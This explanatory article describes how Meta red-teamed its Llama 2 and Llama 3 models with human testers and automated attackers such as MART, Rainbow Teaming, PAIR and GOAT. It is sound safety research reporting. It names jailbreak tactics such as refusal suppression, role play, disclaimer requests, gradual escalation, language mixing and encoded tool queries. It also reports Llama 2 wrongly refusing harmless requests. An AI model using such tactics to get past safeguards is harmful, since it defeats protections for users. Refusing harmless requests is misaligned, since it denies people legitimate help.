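# How Meta combined human and automated red teaming for Llama models

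## How people red-teamed Llama 2

Llama is Meta's family of large language models. A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and further training enables it to answer questions and hold a conversation. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It also released Llama 2-Chat, a version of each size tuned for dialogue.

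Testing before release mattered more for Llama 2 than it would for a model that stays on its maker's servers, because anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, block an account or replace the model with a fixed version. Meta cannot do any of this to a copy of Llama 2 on someone else's computer. TIME, covering a 2023 red-teaming event at the Royal Society, noted that people could use Llama 2 without Meta's oversight and that some AI safety advocates had criticised the company for this. Meta (2023) argued in its release announcement that open access is safer, because outside developers and researchers can stress-test the models and find problems fast. That may be true, but a fix reaches only the people who choose to download the new version.

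Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and reduce its weaknesses. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews with people who attack language models, traces the term to military exercises. It describes the use of red teaming on language models as new, since formal teams barely existed at the time. Testers write adversarial prompts, inputs meant to draw an unsafe response. A response that breaks the developer's safety policy is called a violating response.

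Developers also run benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, but these cover only what somebody thought of in advance. In the lecture *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, Canton (2023), Meta's head of Responsible AI, warned that benchmarks "do not tell the whole story" and recommended red teaming to explore rare failures. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that Meta published with the models, gives the same reason for red teaming. Good average scores can hide very infrequent failures, which can still cause noticeable problems.

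### From an attack to a training example

Meta addressed the weaknesses it found by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on chosen examples. Many of these examples came from attacks written by people.

In the simplest version, a person writes an adversarial prompt and then the safe answer the model should have given. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Touvron and colleagues collected only a few thousand of these safety demonstrations before changing methods, because the model soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.

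The new method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers instead of writing them. An annotator writes an adversarial prompt, reads answers from different variants of the model and picks the safest. The choices train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training pushes down the quantity

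$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and it grows when the scores are the wrong way round. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, because the two aims sometimes conflict.

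The chat model then produced several answers to a stored adversarial prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the best one, so training could continue without a person reading every answer. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a scam email requesting $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, and the final version declined.

### Inside the exercises

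Meta's red-teaming exercises involved more than 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Some were specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, social media misinformation, law, civil rights, machine learning and creative writing. Touvron and colleagues also mention that the testers came from a range of socioeconomic, gender, ethnic and racial backgrounds.

The organisers gave each participant definitions of the risk categories and only a few examples of risky conversations. Touvron and colleagues do not explain why the briefing was so short. A plausible reason is that more examples would have drawn everyone towards the same attacks.

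Each participant then joined a subteam that focused on one category of risk or one type of attack. The risks included criminal planning, human trafficking, controlled substances, sexually explicit content, privacy violations and unqualified health or financial advice. The attack types included hypothetical questions, misspelt or malformed inputs, and extended dialogues that spread an attack over several messages (multi-turn attacks). After each dialogue, the tester recorded which areas of risk it involved and rated the degree of risk on a five-point scale.

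All of this work targeted only answers in English, though testers also wrote prompts in other languages because switching language is a well-known way around a model's safety training. Meta separately tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not publish the tasks or any comparison with what a person could learn from a search engine, so an outsider cannot tell what "marginal" meant.

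The testers' remarks are more informative than a count of violations, which would not have distinguished between the kinds of failure they described. The earliest models tended to produce unsafe content without indicating that anything was wrong with it. Slightly later ones would call the content inappropriate and then supply it anyway, a fault that Touvron and colleagues report fixing in the latest models. One tester found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably drew out material that the model withheld when asked directly, so the creative writers among the testers were presumably useful here. Another had most success by wrapping the harmful request in positive, uplifting language. Meta learned from these remarks that its early models were reacting to the wording of a request, and that further safety training had to cover disguised versions of requests the models already refused when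 put plainly.

After each exercise, staff analysed the length of the dialogues, the spread of risk areas and the ratings. Meta then used the dialogues for fine-tuning and for what the paper calls "model feedback training", which probably means training the reward models.

Meta also commissioned third parties to attack the tuned models. In its October reply to the UK AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) counted as further outside testing a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. That event took place in August, a month after Llama 2's release, so it may have informed later models but could not have affected the weights people downloaded in July. According to the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), organisers were still analysing the results at the end of August.

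### Counting successful attacks

Meta repeated the exercises over several months, on each new version of the model as it appeared inside the company. To track progress, Touvron and colleagues defined a measure they call γ (gamma), the average number of prompts drawing a violating response that one person creates in one hour:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{prompts that draw a violating response}}{\text{people} \times \text{hours}}$$

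On the 7-billion-parameter model, γ, the average number of successful attack prompts each tester found per hour, fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. On average, the time a tester needed to find one rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

Touvron and colleagues call γ the model's "robustness", which is confusing because a lower number is better. γ measures how productive the attackers are, and it depends on them as much as on the model. If the later teams were less skilled or worked on harder risk categories, γ would fall even if the model had not changed. A model that refused every request would also score zero, the best possible result. Touvron and colleagues do not give the team size, total hours or error range for the two figures, or say whether the same people took part at the start and the end. They present the result as an example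 and give no equivalent for the larger models. γ fell by three quarters, so some real improvement seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

Meta also tested each new candidate model on the prompts that had drawn violating responses in earlier exercises. The rejection rate, or the share of these prompts that no longer worked, averaged 90%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because the exercises also supplied training data, and the paper does not say that Meta kept the re-tested prompts out of it. A model may learn to refuse the attacks it was trained on but still comply with a new one based on the same idea. γ is better evidence because testers had to write new prompts in each round.

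Both measures took people's time. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 and published its test results, but held back the weights "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team".

### Three efforts that are easy to confuse

Later accounts tend to conflate the different kinds of human work Meta did. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a group of 350 experts generating attack samples for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues claimed only that the group had over 350 people, including experts. Their wording invited some of the confusion, because they also use the phrase "perform red teaming" for the separate job of the annotators who wrote prompts for the training sets.

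The annotators worked in weekly batches, writing prompts and comparing responses for RLHF. Their instructions combined a risk category (crime, hateful or harmful activity, unqualified advice) with an attack style such as false premises, role play, metaphor or misspelling. Meta chose the annotators through four tests. In one, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26. Selecting for agreement makes sense when people's judgments will train a reward model, because inconsistent ratings add noise to the training data. Meta took almost the opposite approach with the 350 red teamers, choosing people who would think of different things.

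The annotators' attacks drew at least one unsafe answer in more than half of the safety comparisons. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of comparisons, and only one was unsafe in another 18%. These figures pool versions of the model from across its development.

Meta ran the final safety evaluation separately. It collected roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, 1,351 of them single messages and 623 multi-turn, and put them to Llama 2-Chat and rival models. Touvron and colleagues do not say who wrote the prompts. Three raters scored each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate, the share of prompts that drew a violating answer, was comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and the open models in the comparison. Multi-turn conversations produced more violations across the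 models. Meta warned that the raters applied content standards that probably favour Llama 2-Chat, whose training had followed Meta's own guidelines.

An evaluation with fixed prompts asks every model the same questions, so readers can compare the models' violation rates. The 350 red teamers could change tactics when something failed, so there is no way to convert between a violation rate and γ, the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response.

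### What software did

In Llama 2's safety work, Meta used automation mostly to judge and reuse what people had written. The safety reward model scored thousands of answers. On Meta's own test set, its scores matched the annotator's choice 64.5% of the time overall, 94.3% of the time when the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better, and only slightly more often than chance when the two answers were close.

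Meta also used templates to write safety instructions automatically, for a technique called context distillation. Touvron and colleagues placed a short instruction before an adversarial prompt, telling the model to behave as a responsible and safe assistant. The templates varied the wording with adjectives such as "respectful" or "wise". The model gave a safer answer with the instruction present, and Meta then fine-tuned it to give that answer without the instruction. Because the technique sometimes made a good answer vaguer, Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

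None of this software wrote attacks, and the paper's safety sections describe no attacker model (a language model that generates adversarial prompts), although the idea had already been published. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, describes how Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one copy of the language model Gopher could write test questions for another without human involvement. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (2024) calls this "model red teaming" to distinguish it from human red teaming.

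Touvron and colleagues do not discuss why they left out automated red teaming. The usual argument for it is that it saves labour. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, reports that so many researchers look for automatic methods because varied prompts take creativity and effort. In the August edition of its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a handbook first released with Llama 2 in July, Meta told outside developers that regular re-testing needs some automated evaluation and that human labelling "can be expensive". That advice was about judging answers. Automating the attacks came later, and by the time of *Taming the Beast*, a talk by Meta staff on the Llama 3 red team, one of the speakers, Maya Pavlova, was working mainly on bridging manual and automated red teaming.

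### Refusing too much

Training a model on attacks can make it too cautious with ordinary users. To measure this effect, Touvron and colleagues trained six variants on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, ranging from none to all. As they added safety data, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores held steady. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and staff found a problem that didn't show up in the averages only by talking to the model.

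The problem was false refusal, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. Meta built a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on two sets of prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, the false refusal rate was about 0.05% (8 of roughly 16,000 prompts), even when the model was trained on all the safety data. On a set of 210 borderline prompts, which look unsafe but are harmless, the rate ranged from 15% to 27% and increased with the amount of safety data. The model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, saying that crack is a dangerous drug, and declined to help with a "bomb drink" for a party. Touvron and colleagues concede that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far".

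The 0.05% figure applied only to a set of everyday prompts and may well be right for those. Early readers of the paper mocked it, a little unfairly, and users were soon trading examples of absurd refusals. The figure has little bearing on harmless questions full of alarming words, such as a nurse's about overdoses or a novelist's about a murder, and the borderline result is a better guide to how the model handles those.

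A more serious criticism concerned the open weights. Meta describes its red teamers as attacking through conversation, which is how an outsider would have to attack a model on a company's server. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and conversation-based tests don't measure how hard that is. Commentators were pointing to "uncensored" versions of Llama 2 within weeks. Over-refusal probably made matters worse by giving people with harmless purposes a reason to look for such versions.

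### The people behind the numbers

Touvron and colleagues thank 21 red-team organisers by name, but they do not say how many of the 350 participants were employees, contractors or vendors' staff. They also give no hours, pay, countries of residence or demographic figures, and they mention no support for the workers who wrote requests about trafficking or terrorism.

Publishing such details was feasible. *STAR* (2024), a smaller red-teaming study, reports 1,614 hours of attacking and 1,622 of annotation, states that participants earned at least the living wage where they lived, and tabulates their ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability status. Its tables also show a weakness of the study, which is that every participant lived in the United States. Readers can't check Meta's claim of a diverse team in this way. Without Meta's hours, they also can't multiply γ by the hours to get the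 number of successful attacks, or judge how much testing supports the reported fall in γ from 1.8 to 0.45.

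## How language models wrote attack prompts for safety training

For Llama 2, people wrote the attack prompts, and Meta used software mainly to judge and reuse them. A year later, Meta was also using language models to write attack prompts. It released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the Llama 3.1 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models.

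People still wrote most of the safety training data, which Meta obtained through outside vendors. Meta found that this data could be "prone to errors and inconsistencies", particularly for safety policies with fine distinctions. Meta also found in experiments that quality mattered more than quantity, so it built AI-assisted annotation tools to help check the data.

Meta then added adversarial prompts written by a language model to improve the data's "quality and coverage". It names three techniques. With in-context learning, a model receives instructions and sample attacks in its prompt and writes more attacks, without any change to its weights. With guided mutation, a model rewrites an existing attack, called a seed prompt, to use a newly discovered method. Rainbow Teaming is a search algorithm that tries to fill a grid with attacks of different kinds.

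Meta does not give the number of synthetic prompts or compare models trained with and without them. The evidence that such prompts make useful training data comes from two papers that Meta staff wrote with university colleagues.

### Training an attacker and a target in turn

The earlier of the two papers, *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), appeared in November 2023, four months after Llama 2. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set out to automate attack writing as well, because doing it by hand was slow and expensive.

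The researchers took the 65-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, gave it basic training in following instructions and made two copies, an attacker model and a target model. They also collected about 2,400 hand-written seed prompts, following Llama 2's scheme of risk categories and attack types. Roughly 1,700 went into training and 700 into a test set. The attacker first learned to produce one seed prompt when given another with the same category and style.

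In each round, the attacker wrote variations on attacks that had already worked, and the target answered them. Two reward models of the kind Meta had built for Llama 2 then scored each answer for safety ($s$) and helpfulness ($h$). The scores determined where the material went:

- If $s < \theta_{\text{attack}}$, the attack had worked, and the prompt became training data for the attacker.
- If $s > \theta_{\text{safe}}$ and $h > \theta_{\text{help}}$, the answer became training data for the target.

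The $\theta$ values are cut-offs that the researchers set. For the target's training data, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best. The helpfulness condition was meant to stop the target from learning to refuse everything curtly. In one example, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it did not qualify.

After four rounds, the violation rate on the test set had fallen 84.7%, from 31.4% to 4.8%. The safety reward model that measured those rates had also selected the training data, so Ge and colleagues asked human raters to check the same test set.

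| Model | Violation rate, reward model | Violation rate, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B before MART | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA 65B after four rounds | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2.1% | 4.2% |

MART cut violations by a little over half, by the human count. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way could overfit to the reward model, scoring well without becoming equally safe. The table only weakly supports that worry, because the reward model also missed about half of the violations by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not trained on the reward model's scores. The reward model seems to exaggerate differences in safety between models generally. Llama 2-Chat, which had been through far more human red teaming, still did better on both measures.

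The target improved faster than the attacker after the second round. The attacker's new prompts drew violations 29.7% of the time in the first round, 31.9% in the second, 20.3% in the third and 10.2% in the fourth. The researchers stopped there because too few attacks were working to provide enough training data for a fifth round. They suspected that further progress would need attacks from other automated methods or from people.

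In one of MART's comparisons, an attacker that only saw examples in its prompt, and was never trained on its successes, drew the fewest violations and improved the target least. This method is close to the in-context learning Meta later used for Llama 3, although a stronger model with better instructions might well have done better. Meta does not list MART among its techniques for Llama 3.

### Filling a grid with attacks

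An automated attacker scored only on success tends to find one trick and repeat it. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. This is a problem for safety training because a thousand versions of one trick mostly teach a model to resist that trick.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, avoided it by adapting MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. An ordinary optimiser looks for the prompt $x$ with the highest score $f(x)$. MAP-Elites divides the possible prompts into cells and looks for the best one in each cell $z$:

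$$x_z^{*} = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x)=z} f(x)$$

Here $d(x)$ is the cell that prompt $x$ belongs to. Each attack is compared only with others in the same cell, so a mediocre one can be kept if it is the best in its cell.

The safety testing grid crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles, making 100 cells. The risks included fraud, self-harm, cybercrime and terrorism. The styles included slang, role play, misspellings, emotional manipulation and historical scenarios.

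The algorithm picks a parent prompt at random from anywhere in the grid. It also picks a destination cell, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. For example, the parent might be a role-play prompt about planning a break-in, and the destination might be the cell for fraud requests written with misspellings. The attacker model, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B, then rewrites the parent twice, first changing the subject to fraud and then adding misspellings. The algorithm discards the result if it is still too close to the parent's wording, which happened to about 24% of rewrites.

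The target model then answers the new prompt. A judge model, also Llama 2 70B, compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt and picks the more unsafe one. It repeats the comparison several times with the order swapped, because language models can favour an answer because of its position. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the current one. Either way, the break-in prompt stays in its own cell and can become a parent again.

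Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the comparisons with a score from Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. The resulting attacks did better when assessed by Llama Guard but worse when assessed by OpenAI's GPT-4, so the search had apparently exploited Llama Guard's mistakes. The search also stalled once prompts reached the maximum score. Comparisons have no maximum, so the search can keep replacing successful attacks with stronger ones.

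Two further experiments show what seeking diverse prompts added. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for similar wording, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that drew a response judged unsafe, rose from 92% to 99%. But self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts repeat one another, nearly doubled from 0.42 to 0.79. Judged by ASR alone, the more repetitive grid would have looked better. In the other experiment, the search did worse when they allowed a prompt to change only within its own cell. An attack developed for one kind of harm can evidently be a useful starting point for another.

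One run of the method took about two days and 14,000 batches of model calls, and more than half of those calls went to the judge. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant, calls this pairwise judging inefficient and criticises the original for keeping only one prompt per cell, which limits diversity.

### From 92% to 0.3%, and back to 39%

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew responses from Llama 2-chat 7B that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The rate was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B and 98% for two other open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

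The ASR covers only the 100 prompts left at the end of a run that generates tens of thousands of candidates, so 92% is not the share of all attacks on a Llama model that succeed. It means that nearly every combination of risk and style had at least one prompt that worked, which is still a poor result for models that had been through safety training. The Llama 3 model in this test was the April release, so the 92% doesn't measure how well Llama 3.1 resisted such attacks after Meta had added Rainbow Teaming prompts to its training.

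Samvelyan and colleagues tested the prompts as training data on the older Llama 2-chat 7B. They ran the search 15 times, producing 15 grids and 1,500 prompts. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of the grids, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on those prompts and refusals. On the 300 prompts in the other three grids, which they held out for testing, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%.

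They then ran Rainbow Teaming afresh against the fine-tuned model, and it reached an ASR of 39%.

The two results differ because the held-out prompts, although new to the model, came from the same search against the same earlier version of it. They probably shared many of the training prompts' tricks and wording. The 0.3% result shows that the model had learned to refuse attacks like these. The fresh run could search for attacks that still worked after the fine-tuning, as a determined person would, so 39% is the better measure of how vulnerable the model remained. Meta's re-tests of old attack prompts on Llama 2 had the same limitation as the held-out test.

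Even so, a drop from 92% to 39% against the same search is substantial. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of attack and fine-tuning to reduce the figure further, but they did not run them. Later researchers have trained the attacker and defender together. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained alongside a changing defender found 17.8% more diverse attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. Meta researchers also trained the two jointly in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025).

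After fine-tuning, the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, and its helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. But Samvelyan and colleagues report no test for false refusal on borderline prompts, the harmless requests that Llama 2 had wrongly refused. A model fine-tuned only on refusals might refuse these too.

For Llama 3, Meta collected borderline prompts that closely resembled the adversarial ones and trained the model to answer them helpfully. It used a higher proportion of these prompts in difficult risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety.

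### How reliable the judge models were

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model to classify what is unsafe. To check those classifications, four of the Rainbow Teaming researchers labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses without knowing what success rate the automated judges had found. Two humans agreed 83% of the time, a human and GPT-4 81%, and a human and Llama Guard 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that the two models were good substitutes for human judges.

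That is reasonable for GPT-4, but the percentages overstate how well all the raters agree. The humans called about 70% of the responses unsafe, and two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 58% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the published rates convert to roughly 0.6 for two humans, 0.56 for a human and GPT-4, and 0.44 for a human and Llama Guard. The sample was small, and all of it came from attacks on Llama 2.

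The automated judges were less accurate in cybersecurity. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to find prompts that led four models to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The automated evaluation counted every prompt in the final grids as a success. Human experts judged 94% successful for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for the smaller of two CodeLlama programming models, and 80% for the larger model in each family. The same kind of automated judging had guided the search, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the prompts worked. The safety experiments were better designed in this respect, because Llama 2 70B chose the winning prompts and different models, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, measured the final attack success rate.

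Even two judges that were not used to select the winning prompts could disagree widely. In another test, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specified harmful behaviours. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, and the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR, an automated method that refines one attack through repeated attempts, by either count, but the gap between the counts leaves its actual success rate uncertain.

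The choice of evaluator sometimes also changes which model appears more vulnerable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same responses from Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. For one type of attack, a human annotator found almost no difference between the models, with attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, while another rated Llama 3 as more so. The second had flagged dozens of Llama 3 responses that were mostly refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

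*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of 6,642 responses to attacks harmful, although one automated judge had marked them all as harmful. Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The sample was deliberately hard because it left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so the result does not mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use.

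Judges have done much better in other checks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and its few errors overstated the attacks' success. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) agreed with experts on 86.7% of 270 responses but tended to miss violations. A judge that does well on one set of attacks can't be assumed to do well on another.

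If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the prompt enters the grid as a successful attack, and fine-tuning may teach the model to refuse a request it had handled properly. If the judge misses a harmful answer, a working attack may drop out of the grid and never reach the training set.

### What people still had to do

Rainbow Teaming can start without any seed prompts, whereas MART needed about 2,400, but people still have to decide what it looks for. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ten risks and ten attack styles in advance and acknowledge as a limitation that the algorithm cannot add to them. The grid therefore excludes any new attack style that users invent. It also excludes multi-turn attacks, as MART did, even though these had drawn more violations than single-turn attacks in Llama 2's evaluation.

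The researchers also wrote the judge's instructions and the examples that showed the attacker model how to carry out each style. They kept the attacker's instructions private to prevent misuse.

For Llama 3, guided mutation needed new attack methods to apply to old prompts, and Meta's human red team was one source of them. Annotators wrote responses to safety prompts according to the company's guidelines. Humans also wrote the prompts in Meta's internal safety benchmarks, so a model trained partly on machine-written attacks was tested on prompts that did not come from the same generator.

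Samvelyan and colleagues seem to have been unsure how much human work their method could replace. They call it "highly competitive as a substitute for crowd-sourced data" when discussing its cost, but call its prompts "a valuable complement" to such data when discussing its limitations. Meta used the prompts as a complement for Llama 3, adding them to a mainly human-written dataset.

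## How people and automated conversations tested Llama 3

Meta used the machine-written prompts to train Llama 3. The company ran recurring red-teaming exercises during development to find out what the model still got wrong. People attacked the model by hand, and a second language model conversed with it for some kinds of attack.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the red team's fields as cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and integrity (the technology industry's term for dealing with abuse on a platform). Content specialists who knew particular countries tested the model in other languages. Experts inside and outside Meta helped to list risks in critical areas. The team seems to have been more specialised than the one for Llama 2, which had more than 350 people, including lawyers and creative writers. Pavlova and Evtimov presented the Llama 3 team's work at the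 DEF CON 32 hacker convention in August 2024 with their colleagues Joanna Bitton, an original member of Facebook's AI red team, and Aaron Grattafiori, who had led Meta's cybersecurity red team for more than six years.

### One capability at a time

Llama 3.1 could work in eight languages, take in long documents and use tools such as web search, so it could fail in more ways than Llama 2. The red team first tested each capability separately within particular high-risk categories, then several together. Testing them separately first presumably made failures easier to trace. The testers concentrated on attacks that anyone could type into a chat, because Meta considered these the most realistic. As with Llama 2, the testing did not cover attacks that change the open weights.

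Several attacks in English worked on successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), especially when testers combined them. In refusal suppression, testers dictated the answer's format or banned certain phrases, which ruled out the model's usual ways of declining. Testers also presented harmful requests as hypothetical or fictional. In role play, they gave the model a harmful character to play, or posed as someone with a harmless reason for asking.

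Asking the model to include disclaimers and warnings also helped elicit harmful content. Meta assumes this let the model comply while still doing something that resembled its safety training. Early versions of Llama 2 had a related fault, calling content inappropriate and then supplying it.

In gradual escalation, the tester began with a more or less harmless request and then asked for more and more extreme versions over several messages. Once the model had given a violating response, getting it back to safe answers could be difficult, and Meta expected this problem to grow as models handled longer conversations. The red team found that multi-turn conversations generally led to more harmful outputs. Meta gives no figures for this, but Llama 2's evaluation had similar results.

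In the multilingual tests, mixing languages within a prompt or conversation led to violations more easily than using one language. Attacks in languages with little training data also produced violations, but the answers were often too poor to be much use to an attacker.

Later evidence supports that last observation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and gave them to three open models, including Llama 2 7B. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a judge model also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

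Slang and cultural references caused similar confusion for Meta's testers. An answer could look like a violation at first when the model had only misunderstood the reference. Noticing this takes someone who knows the language and the place, so the country specialists were probably hard to replace.

Testers also attacked the model through its tools. When a tester asked for several tools at once, one for a harmful purpose, early checkpoints sometimes ran them all. Fragmented or encoded text could trigger a search that the model would normally refuse. Testers could also reword a search query over several messages until a harmful version went through. Meta attributes some of these failures to early checkpoints, which suggests it fixed them, but it does not report how often they still occurred at release.

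A separate team of experts tested for child safety risks. They used what Meta calls "objective based methodologies", which probably means starting from a specific harmful outcome and trying different routes to it. Content specialists also looked for violations that depended on the norms of a particular market. Meta used the sessions to expand its benchmarks and decide what further fine-tuning the model needed, but it published no results from them. There are good reasons to keep the attacks private, though a summary of how often they worked would have been less risky to publish.

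### From findings to benchmarks

A red teamer who finds a new attack shows that the model has a weakness, but not how common the weakness is or whether the next version still has it. Meta used benchmarks to measure both, and built its own because existing ones did not cover many of Llama 3's new capabilities well enough.

People wrote the prompts for each category of risk. Meta used adversarial prompts, which ranged from blunt requests to sophisticated attacks, to measure the violation rate, and borderline prompts to measure false refusals. The benchmarks contained more than 4,000 prompts per capability or language, including both single messages and multi-turn conversations. Native speakers wrote prompts in languages other than English, and Meta sometimes added translations of English prompts.

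The red team's findings went into both these benchmarks and the training data. This overlap could make the model look safer than it is, as could the re-tests of old attacks on Llama 2. Meta reports that the teams building the model could not see the prompts for its general human evaluations, but does not say the same of the safety benchmarks.

On these tests, the 405-billion-parameter model had a significantly lower violation rate than a rival open model, but refused more harmless prompts. Adding Llama Guard 3 to screen prompts and answers cut violations in English by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. Meta did not name the competitors because outsiders could not reproduce the results.

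Meta also ran two uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with the internet. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the cyberattack study, in which 62 Meta employees tried one hacking challenge without Llama 3 405B and then another with it. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the other study, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and those with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

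The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that it saw no evidence of biological weapons tests on a version without guardrails. The objection is reasonable because the model has open weights. Meta did use versions of Llama 3 without the usual safety tuning in a separate test of phishing.

### PAIR: propose, observe, score, revise

For some techniques and risk categories in English, Meta used what it calls "adversarial multi-turn automation similar to PAIR" (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR as a less laborious alternative to writing attacks by hand.

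A person first gives the attacker model a harmful objective and instructions built around one of three approaches: logical appeal, an appeal to authority, or role play. PAIR then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge model scores the exchange as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, assesses what to improve and writes a revised prompt.

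The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 loops in parallel, each with up to three attempts, for a maximum of 90 prompts per goal. They tested PAIR on the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with Llama Guard as the judge. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the goals against Vicuna 13B, 48% against GPT-4 and 4% against Llama 2 7B.

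PAIR's attacker model sees the full history of its attempts, but the target model receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. PAIR therefore searches for a single message that works, and can't escalate gradually or use the target's earlier answers against it. Meta describes its own automation as multi-turn, so the target presumably saw the earlier turns too, but Meta does not explain how it adapted the method.

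### What Meta left out

Meta says in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published on the day of the Llama 3.1 release, that it used "both human and AI-enabled red teaming". It adds that manual and AI-assisted tests checked whether the model had memorised information about private individuals.

Meta doesn't give the size of the red team, the hours it worked or the share of attacks that came from automation. It doesn't identify the attacker model, or the techniques and risk categories that the automation covered. It also doesn't report results for people and automation separately, so readers can't tell whether the automated conversations found anything that people had missed, or whether the finding about multi-turn conversations came from people, automation or both. For Llama 2, Meta did publish the number of participants and γ, the number of successful attack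 prompts per person per hour.

### GOAT: an attacker that holds a conversation

Meta's red-team staff published a more detailed account of automated conversations in October 2024, less than three months after the Llama 3.1 release. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, a system in which an attacker model talks to a target model over several turns. All four DEF CON speakers helped create GOAT, and their August talk was billed as covering a "novel approach to multi-turn adversarial AI agents". GOAT may have grown out of the automation that Meta used on Llama 3, but Pavlova and colleagues don't make that connection.

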